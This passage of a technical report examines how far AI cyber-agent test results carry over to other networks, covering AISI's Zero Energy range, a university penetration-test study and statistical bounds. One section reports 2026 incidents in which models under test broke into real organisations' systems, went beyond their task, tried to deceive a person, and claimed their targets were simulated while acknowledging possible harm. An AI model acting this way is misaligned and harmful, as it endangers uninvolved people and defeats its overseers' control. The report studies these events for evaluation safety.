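These corrections can't be added up, because only the direction of most of them is known, not the size. Measuring the size would take a comparison in which only one condition changes. AISI plans one such comparison for the next version of the range, with some runs starting outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. Running the same models with and without a security team would be at least as useful.

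### Twelve runs on one network

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model usually succeeds on Zero Energy. If its true success rate there were 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. The runs are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other networks, because all twelve had the same machines, protections and configuration mistake.

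A hypothetical model that succeeds in every run on every network is certain to score 12 out of 12 if an evaluator runs it twelve times on one randomly chosen network. A second hypothetical model that succeeds in every run on half of all networks, and fails in every run on the other half, has a 50 per cent chance of the same score. Increasing the number of runs to 1,200 would not change its chance of a perfect score, but running it once on each of twelve randomly chosen networks would reduce that chance to 1 in 4,096.

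The general formula separates the two sources of variation. With k networks chosen at random and m runs on each,

variance of the average score = B / k + W / (k × m)

B is the variance of the success rate between networks, and W is the average variance between runs on the same network. Extra runs on the same networks reduce only the second term. For the second imaginary model, B is 0.25 and W is 0. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, so it is 0.5 for twelve runs on one network and 0.14 for one run on each of twelve networks.

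B can't be estimated from only one network, since a single success rate has no spread. Pooling the two Astra models' 23 successes doesn't help, because they all came from the same network. Specialists designed Zero Energy to be difficult, so it isn't a random choice from any population of networks. A confidence bound over networks would need several networks drawn from a defined population.

Other tests suggest that the variation is large. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the simulation in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, an earlier range with a 32-step attack, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The same model never succeeded on Zero Energy. Someone who had seen only its score on The Last Ones could easily have expected a better result.

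Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, also ran GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of scenarios that each require a complete attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but these success rates are very different from the 100 and 0 per cent on Zero Energy. Robot simulators often had the same problem with success rates. The different networks may not explain the whole gap, since the two organisations also ran their tests under different conditions.

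Even an average over many scenarios doesn't show how much a model's success rate varies between them. An average of 59 per cent could come from a model that succeeds in 59 per cent of its attempts at every scenario, or from one that always succeeds at some scenarios and never at others. The difference matters to a network's owner, because in the second case the risk depends almost entirely on the kind of network they have.

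A failure on one range can also be hard to generalise. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show weakness on industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

OpenAI's highest risk category for cybersecurity, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A test on a single network can show that a model is able to do this, and AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category. Determining whether the model would succeed against most hardened companies requires tests on a sample of networks.

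### When every strong model passes

Success rates on Zero Energy clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but they don't show which Astra model is better, because neither failed a completed run. A stronger successor would also score 100 per cent. Researchers call such a test saturated, and the robot benchmark LIBERO was close to saturation.

Time and cost are still somewhat informative because they can keep improving after the success rate has reached its limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40 per cent as much. But these figures come from one network, and a model that solves an easy network faster won't necessarily solve a harder one more often.

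Partial credit would help distinguish between models that fail to complete an attack. On The Last Ones, evaluators can count how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so a model that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start. Zero Energy is more realistic in that it has no planted route, but this means nobody knows in advance which steps an attack will need, and evaluators have no list to score against. It is therefore harder to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close to succeeding.

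Saturation also undermines forecasts. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long human experts need. Finding that limit requires tasks that the model fails. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026 the best models were completing the longest tasks so reliably that removing the cap on tokens would have made the estimates unreliable. The researchers warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

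New ranges have not stayed difficult for long. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and a newer version of the model soon completed both of the institute's earlier ranges, according to The Decoder. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described several other groups building new tests for the same reason, and quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years were saturating within months.

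Evaluators can't easily build a range of a chosen difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, says The Last Ones range has about 20 machines and takes a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder but can't put a number on the difference. As Thesis9 notes, comparing five months of building with five hours of attacking doesn't supply that number, because making a test is a different task from passing it. Timing human experts on Zero Energy would give a better comparison.

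The challenges that people consider hard may not be the ones a model fails most often. On FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges labelled "Hard" but only 30 per cent of those labelled "Medium". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 and 15 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so that category could still distinguish stronger models from these two.

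An older range can remain useful for testing weaker models. The Last Ones no longer separates the strongest models well, but in the comparison that The Decoder describes, it still showed models with downloadable weights about seven months behind the leading closed models. NIST has used it to assess one model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3. A set of ranges at several levels of difficulty would stay useful for longer than a single very hard one. If the ranges also differed in layout and software, the set would begin to measure how much performance varies between networks.

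## Agents on live networks: a university study and the 2026 test incidents

The earlier cases used a range and emulated networks built for experiments. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, instead sent agents onto a network in daily use at a large research university, with the university's permission. The task was a penetration test, in which a network's owner invites people to look for weaknesses so that it can fix them. Ten security professionals did the same task for comparison.

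### The rules of the university test

The test covered the university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, with some Windows machines and many smaller connected devices. Every participant had a student-level account and worked from the same kind of virtual machine. Each professional received $2,000 and was expected to work for about ten hours during four days of access.

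The researchers entered their own agent, ARTEMIS, in two configurations. In both, a supervising model assigns tasks to other copies of a language model, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. One configuration used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted. The researchers also entered six existing agents, counting CyAgent twice because it ran with two different models.

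A participant's score is the sum, over all valid findings, of

technical complexity + severity weight

The severity weight is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a finding that is only informative. If the participant demonstrated the weakness's effect, technical complexity is the difficulty of detecting the weakness plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant only confirmed that the weakness existed, technical complexity is the detection difficulty minus a fifth of the exploitation difficulty. For example, suppose a weakness rates 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation, and its severity is high, which adds 5 points. Demonstrating its effect earns 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 points, and only confirming that it exists earns 4 − 1 + 5 = 8.

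Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any such score is subjective. They chose to reward difficult findings, whereas ordinary penetration tests favour the easy ones that an attacker would try first. Their formula also deducts nothing for false reports, which the owner's staff have to spend time checking.

A researcher watched each agent the whole time and could stop it. Someone from the university's IT department watched the network for signs of trouble. The researchers saw no participant, human or AI, leave the permitted subnets or do anything unsafe.

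### Second place among ten professionals

The table gives the results for all the agents that found something, and for four of the ten professionals.

| Participant | Rank | Reports | Share valid | Severity | Complexity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
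| Professional 4 | 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Professional 7 | 13 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration made nine valid findings and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, outscored only two, and CyAgent outscored none. The other three existing agents found nothing. Two refused the task and the third stalled at the start, so at least the two refusals don't show how skilled those agents are.

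ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or the number of valid findings. But its lead over the third-placed participant was only 5.2 points, less than the severity weight of one critical finding, and each configuration ran only once. The winner had the advantage of having studied the outward-facing part of the network before the test began.

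According to the study's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 configuration came seventh, while the one that came second cost $59 an hour.

### What the laboratory scores missed

Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges in which the agent has to retrieve hidden data, the "flag", from a machine built for the purpose. ARTEMIS succeeded on 48.6 per cent and CyAgent with the same model on 45.9 per cent, a difference of about one challenge. But on the university's live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4.

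CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest Cybench score of the three agents, at 35 per cent, yet did slightly better than CyAgent with GPT-5 on the university network. The correlation between the Cybench and university network scores is 0.56, which means very little with only three agents.

One likely reason for the difference is that a live network has no flag to find, so an agent has to decide for itself where to look and when it has finished. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS adds planning and endurance rather than knowledge of security. Planning and endurance would help little on a challenge confined to one machine.

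A follow-up experiment supports this. The researchers took four weaknesses that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and gave its GPT-5 version five levels of hint, with up to two hours at each level. According to their table, it found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. (Their text assigns one of the successes to a different level.) Because it found each weakness at least once, the researchers conclude that it had trouble noticing weaknesses, not exploiting them. A laboratory challenge makes noticing easier if it directs the agent to a single machine known to have a weakness.

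ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. Across both configurations, 15 of its 22 reports were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71. It also tended to report a finding and move on, while the best professionals kept working on the same machine and found something more serious.

ARTEMIS's other main weakness was graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical vulnerability on a machine that had to be operated through a graphical interface, and both versions of ARTEMIS missed it. Working in text helped on an old machine whose control page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions made a valid finding there, while the professionals gave up. A test range with only new machines would not have shown this advantage.

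### How far one university carries

ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten people, but that result leaves its ability relative to professionals in general uncertain. If the ten were a random sample of professionals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that this ARTEMIS run outscored would be from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited participants through referrals, professional organisations and calls for volunteers. The interval also doesn't account for variation in ARTEMIS's score between runs. Lin and colleagues say their sample is too small for statistical tests.

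As with Zero Energy, the results come from a single network. The ranking might have been different on a bank's network with mostly Windows machines and few forgotten devices. The time limit also matters. A penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks, and the professionals might have used the extra days better or worse than the agents.

The network was live, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measures how well agents find weaknesses among real machines, but not whether they could do so against a security team trying to stop them.

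Newer models are more capable than those in the study. Help Net Security quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. A similar agent built on a current model could almost certainly outperform ARTEMIS, and may no longer have trouble with graphical interfaces.

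Nobody can check this by repeating the test, because the university fixed all the reported weaknesses before the study came out. A new agent would face a more secure network and could score lower even if it were better. Lin and colleagues want to build copies of such environments so that others can repeat the tests. This would make the scores comparable, but the tests would no longer run on a live network.

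### Real systems that nobody had chosen as targets

In 2026 agents also reached live networks without the owners' permission. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left an isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. AISI found a case in its own tests, and Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) mentions another involving Meta.

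These incidents are evidence about transfer because no tester had prepared the targets. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves an AI system can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. In Anthropic's cases, the models broke into real organisations, so skills that testers measured on artificial networks clearly work on some real ones.

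Agents may work only on poorly protected networks. Anthropic reports that the models in its first three incidents used basic methods and did not exploit complex weaknesses. In one incident, the model examined roughly 9,000 systems before it broke into one. Breaking into the weakest of thousands of targets is easier than breaking into a particular company, and network owners mostly want to know whether an agent can do the latter.

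A success rate would require the number of attempts on real systems, including the failures, and nobody has published one. The numbers that are available count other things:

- Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. These were runs in which a model could have had internet access, not runs in which it tried to attack something real. Six divided by 141,006 is about 0.004 per cent, which says how rare the incidents were among those runs, not how often an attack succeeded.
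- AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, or 8 per cent, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside its task. This is the rate at which agents exceeded their task, and the most serious of their attempts failed.

Even the 8 per cent figure doesn't describe a typical agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and the tenth to GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. A single agent took most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, as part of one long effort.

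The count of incidents may also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, but other developers may not have searched as thoroughly. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told the reporters that there may be unknown victims.

The incidents also provide limited evidence about real defenders, whom most range tests leave out. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. But in AISI's most serious case, the person the agent was trying to deceive became suspicious and refused to cooperate. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on someone's vigilance.

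### When the testers describe the setting wrongly

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The testers were therefore measuring behaviour on a live network without knowing it, although evaluators normally assume that they know the test environment and that only the target is uncertain.

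Realistic ranges make this kind of mistake harder for a model to detect, because it can tell less from a network's appearance about whether the network is real. Anthropic points out that test networks commonly contain realistic details, so a convincing company website is not clear evidence that the company exists.

At first Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. The models had reacted to the evidence in different ways:

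- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning, despite considerable evidence that they were real.
- An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when the researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on.

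To test how much Mythos 5's stated belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model's run from various points with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

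In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found the same pattern. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

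These results make it hard to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model had detected the simulation, since a model's statement that nothing is real may be a justification for what it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

It is still uncertain how often the behaviour would occur outside a simulation. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

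Agents can also recognise a test. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a restricted environment worked out the institute's name and the full name of the person running it. An agent with that information could in principle behave better during a test than elsewhere, though AISI didn't check for this. None of these incidents involved a defensive agent, but a defensive agent that mistook a hospital's network for an exercise might shut machines down far too readily.

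Anthropic didn't anticipate the incidents in its checks before release. Those checks had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company has since added one. AISI's test had a related fault. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also went beyond the task in some runs with correct instructions.

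### Safer tests and realistic tests

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of them, with monitoring while a test runs. Internet access is no longer the default and now needs a specific justification. The changes follow the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026).

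Some testers think that sealing models off goes too far. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, whose test environments were used in Anthropic's first three incidents, told the reporters that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, which may include the internet. The incidents are a strong argument against doing so without close monitoring, since they put people at risk who had not agreed to take part.

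*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training. The models can still look things up, without the risk of harming anyone on the live internet. But a stored copy doesn't change or respond as a live service would, so a model trained on it will encounter those differences when it starts work on the real internet.

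AISI's restrictions have a similar drawback. They make its tests safer but less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the same model, so its newer scores may understate what a model could do with open access. AISI could estimate this effect by taking models it had already tested with internet access and rerunning them on the same ranges without it. This would not work for models too new to have scores from before the change.

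## What can be claimed about a network that cannot be described in advance

A network owner deciding whether to install a defender may have results from a few test networks but none from the network the defender will protect next year. Those results can support a claim about next year's network only if the owner assumes something about how it relates to the tested networks. The table lists five options, including making no claim.

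| Claim | Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can succeed on this kind of network | The success did not come from a fault in the test | One success |
| The agent fails on at most a certain share of a population of networks | The test networks are a random sample of that population | Results from many networks |
| The agent never does worse than a certain level on any network in a stated set | The target belongs to the set | A proof, or tests on every network in the set |
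| The agent does well while certain conditions hold, and a fallback takes over when they don't | Somebody can check the conditions in time | Tests of the agent, the monitor and the fallback |
| No claim | None | None |

### One success

A single genuine success shows that an agent can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra's first successful run on Zero Energy showed that it could take control of part of a hardened network, and the other eleven were evidence of how often it would succeed there. A fault in the test can narrow the claim, as Zero Energy's configuration mistake did by giving the models a foothold inside the network.

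Failures are much weaker evidence that an agent can't do something than successes are that it can. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 28 per cent chance of failing twelve times in a row, and an agent that runs out of tokens may succeed with a higher limit.

This kind of claim matters most for attack agents, since one intrusion can do serious harm, but it is of little use to someone buying a defender. In one setting on the Swedish range, the clean-trained policy cut the attack cost by 83 per cent but still left the organisation worse off than it would have been with no defender.

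### A failure rate across many networks

A buyer usually wants to know how often an agent fails. A retail company with 400 shops, each with its own network, could pick 30 shops at random, copy their networks onto a range and run the agent once on each copy. It would have to define failure beforehand, for instance as a worse return than the no-action baseline.

Suppose the agent doesn't fail on any of the 30. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

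p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

So the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate across its shops is no higher than 9.5 per cent. A single failure among the 30 would raise the bound to 14.9 per cent. With no failures, the bound falls slowly as the number of networks grows:

| Networks tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
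| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The same formula gives a bound of 0.1 per cent for 3,000 runs without a failure on one network. But it applies only to that network, and the agent might fail every time on all the others. If the company instead spread the 3,000 runs over 30 shops, with 100 runs on each, the bound for all the shops would still be 9.5 per cent, because the extra runs on each shop, like the repeated runs on Zero Energy, would be no evidence about networks outside the sample.

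The bound also assumes that nobody used the 30 networks to improve or choose the agent. Suppose the company tries ten unrelated agents, each with a true failure rate of 9.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of them has no failures on its 30 networks is about 40 per cent, and the company would pick that one.

NIST has drawn the same distinction for question-and-answer tests of language models. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is "performance across the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". The confidence interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it allows for the chance that a different selection of questions would have given a different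 score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on eight of ten test networks and always fails on the other two. After 20 runs on each network, its success rate on those ten is 80 per cent, with almost no uncertainty. As an estimate of its success rate across the population those networks came from, 80 per cent has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

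NIST also applied a more elaborate statistical model, which estimates the difficulty of each question, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals but required extra assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of questions. In one set, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their scores varied more from question to question. If an agent's results on networks followed the pattern in that set, testing more networks would be more useful than repeating runs.

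### Why nobody can sample "all real networks"

The retail company could draw a random sample because it had a list of its shops and the authority to copy their networks. No such list exists for all the networks in the world. To define that population and sample from it, an evaluator would have to decide whether a home router counts as a network, and whether a bank with 50,000 machines should have the same weight as a dentist with five.

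Many owners would also refuse to take part. Suppose 30 per cent would agree to a test, and the agent succeeds on all 30 networks drawn from this group. Its failure rate on willing owners' networks is at most 9.5 per cent, but on the others it could be as high as 100 per cent. The bound for the whole population is then 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.7 × 100, or about 73 per cent. The evaluator can't assume the two groups are alike, because willing owners may well have better-run networks.

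Networks also change, so a sample drawn this year can't include software that nobody has installed yet. Some networks are far from independent of one another. Thirty offices that one supplier set up from the same template may provide little more information than one.

Robotics has the same problem. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) say that specifying a distribution over real-world environments is extremely challenging. Their method requires independent example environments drawn from the distribution, but not a description of it. It gives a guarantee for new environments from the same distribution, using only the policy's training environments.

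To get this guarantee, the developer chooses a probability distribution over policies before seeing the training environments, and training then shifts it towards policies that do well. If costs run from 0 to 1, a common form of the bound is

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(K + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of training environments, δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, and K measures how far training has shifted the distribution over policies. The K term penalizes fitting the policies closely to the training environments. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and K = 10, the whole square root is 0.09. With only 30 environments it is 0.51, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Testing a finished agent on 30 fresh networks gives a much tighter bound, if those networks are available.

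Using 1,000 simulated training environments, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a simulated ground vehicle would avoid collisions in at least 87.9 per cent of new environments on average. For a small drone the guaranteed figure was 88.6 per cent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a real netted area. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because with only 20 trials the 95 per cent interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The guarantee also strictly covers only environments drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes growing use of such bounds in robotics to certify and train policies.

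For computer networks, then, estimating a failure rate is realistic for one company's branches, one supplier's customers or the output of one network generator. Even a correct rate may not help a particular owner. A shop with an unusual payment system isn't typical of the 400, so its manager has good reason to doubt that the 9.5 per cent applies there.

### The worst case in a stated set

Using a failure rate assumes that failures happen by chance, but an intruder may be able to find out which shops the agent defends badly and attack those. The owner may therefore want a claim about how the agent performs on the worst network in a set.

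The standard mathematical model for this is the robust Markov decision process. Instead of a single set of transition probabilities, the developer specifies a collection U of possible ones and assumes only that the true probabilities are somewhere in it. If V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under the probabilities P, the developer looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over P in U of V(π, P)]

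Suppose an alert appears on a workstation. Restoring the machine loses 1 point, ignoring a real intrusion loses 4, and the owner knows only that between 10 and 40 per cent of such alerts are real. The average loss from ignoring an alert is then between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Restoring always loses 1, so its worst case is better and the robust policy restores the machine. If only 15 per cent of alerts turn out to be real, ignoring them would have lost 0.6 points on average, so the owner has lost an extra 0.4 points per alert to guard against a worst case that didn't occur. These extra losses can add up over a long episode, because the usual method lets the probabilities take their worst values separately in every state. That makes the calculation manageable but often assumes a combination of probabilities that no real network has.

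Judging agents by their average result rather than their worst can change which one looks best. Of the six defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested, Multi-Ensemble lost the fewest points on the original CAGE Challenge 2 network. Across that network and three altered versions, Tuned PPO had the lowest average loss, about 102 points. But it lost 165.6 on one of them, whereas Transfer Learning never lost more than 132.4. An owner who expected one of these four networks, without knowing which, could reasonably choose any of the three defenders, depending on how likely each network was and how much the worst result mattered.

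Random tests are poor evidence for a worst-case claim. If a set contains 120 networks and the agent fails on exactly one, a random sample of 30 has a 75 per cent chance of missing it. The evaluator has to test all 120, each enough times to notice occasional failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent on every network, the agent would need to complete 299 runs on each without a failure, or 35,880 in total. This is easy in a simulator, but it would take about eight years at two hours per run, as on the Swedish range.

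A mathematical proof avoids this testing, but it applies only if the target belongs to the set. Majumdar and colleagues point out that robust methods typically need an explicit description of what is uncertain. Engineers can often measure the uncertainty in a robot's own movements, but describing every environment it might enter is unrealistic. Similarly, a computer network's owner may be able to give limits for how long a restore takes or how often it fails, but can hardly list every program someone might install. Enlarging the set to be safe can also weaken the guarantee. No policy can guarantee much if the set includes both networks on which every alert is false and networks on which every alert is real.

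### Monitored conditions and a fallback

Developers of automated vehicles limit their claims to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. If those conditions stop holding, the vehicle hands control to a person or brings itself to a safe stop. The developer doesn't need to know how well the vehicle would drive in heavy snow, as long as the vehicle reliably recognises snow and stops.

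For a network defender, the conditions might be that the network has at most 50 machines, every machine runs a listed operating system, all log sources are reporting, and false alerts stay below a certain rate. The fallback might be to stop acting and call an analyst. This claim needs evidence that the agent performs well while the conditions hold, that the monitor detects in time when they don't, and that the fallback is acceptable.

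Suppose the conditions hold in 90 per cent of months, and the agent causes a serious failure in 2 per cent of those. In the other 10 per cent of months, the monitor notices the change 70 per cent of the time, and the fallback then fails in 5 per cent of cases. If the monitor misses the change, assume that a failure always follows. The monthly failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.0515

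Of this 5.15 per cent, 3 percentage points come from changes that the monitor missed, so this owner would gain more from improving the monitor than from improving the agent. Mittag and colleagues' benchmark suggests that improving the monitor may be difficult, since the detectors caught strange sensor readings almost at once but largely missed late readings.

The Swedish experiment shows the effect one such condition could have had. The noise-trained policy met more false alerts on the range than in training, so a rule that let it run only at the false-alert rate it was trained on would have correctly treated the range as unfamiliar and never let the policy run there. But if the fallback were to take no action, the owner would have been better off only against the "Guided" attacker, and worse off against the "Exploratory" one.

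The researchers could measure the false-alert rate because they could run the network without an attacker. On a live network, nobody knows for certain which alerts are false, so the owner might be unable to check that condition.

A network defender also has no obvious equivalent of a vehicle stopping at the roadside, because an intruder carries on if the defender stops acting. Majumdar and colleagues describe robots that rely on emergency manoeuvres known to work in every permitted environment, such as a drone flying in circles, and warn that requiring such a manoeuvre can make a robot extremely cautious. A defender could disconnect the whole network, but for a hospital that might be worse than the intrusion. Defenders that revise their model while running can cope with a wider range of conditions, but only those covered by the models they consider.

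### What no learning method can do

When the target could be any network at all, the obstacle is more basic than a shortage of tests. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have labelled examples from a source and only unlabelled examples from a target. They considered three assumptions that might make learning succeed:

- The unlabelled data from the source and the target are similar.
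- Some rule in the family under consideration makes few mistakes on both.
- The correct label for any given record is the same in both. This is the *covariate shift* assumption.

The similarity of the data and the existence of a good joint rule correspond to the terms d and λ in the bound on classification error. If either is missing, the other two assumptions provably can't guarantee success.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that, for some pairs of dissimilar source and target data, any learning method can fail, however many examples it has. For each method and number of examples, there is a possible correct labelling of the target that gives the method at least a 50% chance of mislabelling at least half of the target. This is true even though covariate shift holds and some rule is almost perfect on both source and target.

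Suppose the training network has only office computers, and every record from the target network is a login by a factory controller. These logins could all be harmless or all be malicious, and the training data and the target's unlabelled logs would be the same in either case. A learner therefore produces the same rule in both cases. If that rule misclassifies 30 per cent of the logins when they are all harmless, it misclassifies the other 70 per cent when they are all malicious. The two error rates always add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. In each case, some rule would be right on both the training network and the target, but the data do not show which rule that is.

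The converse theorem covers data from the two networks that look similar under every rule in the family. Even if the correct labels never change, any learner can have at least an even chance of doing no better than guessing when no single rule works on both networks. A common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, doesn't solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

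Later researchers studied how much data a learner needs. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, in some problems no amount of labelled source data can make up for having no sample from the target. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible records grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled records from the target, which are usually easy to collect. That is mildly encouraging for an owner whose network already exists, but it doesn't help with a network that nobody has built yet.

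These theorems are about classification, but an agent that makes a single decision is in the same position as a classifier, so longer tasks can't be easier in general. The theorems prove that hard cases exist, but not that real networks are among them or that transfer usually fails. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) similarly argues that a widely cited hardness result in this field covers only a sub-class of adaptation problems and leaves out the more relevant ones, in which learning would be easy without the shift. That objection seems fair, and many policies in the earlier cases did carry over to slightly different networks. But anyone who relies on such transfer has to assume that the new network is not one of the hard cases, and the training data can't support that assumption.

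If nobody can sample, describe or monitor the target network, nobody can honestly claim that the agent will succeed or fail there. The owner could still let the agent advise human operators, as Dudman and Bull recommend for their defender, while collecting data from the real network. Those data may make one of the other claims possible.

### Carrying a result to a new population

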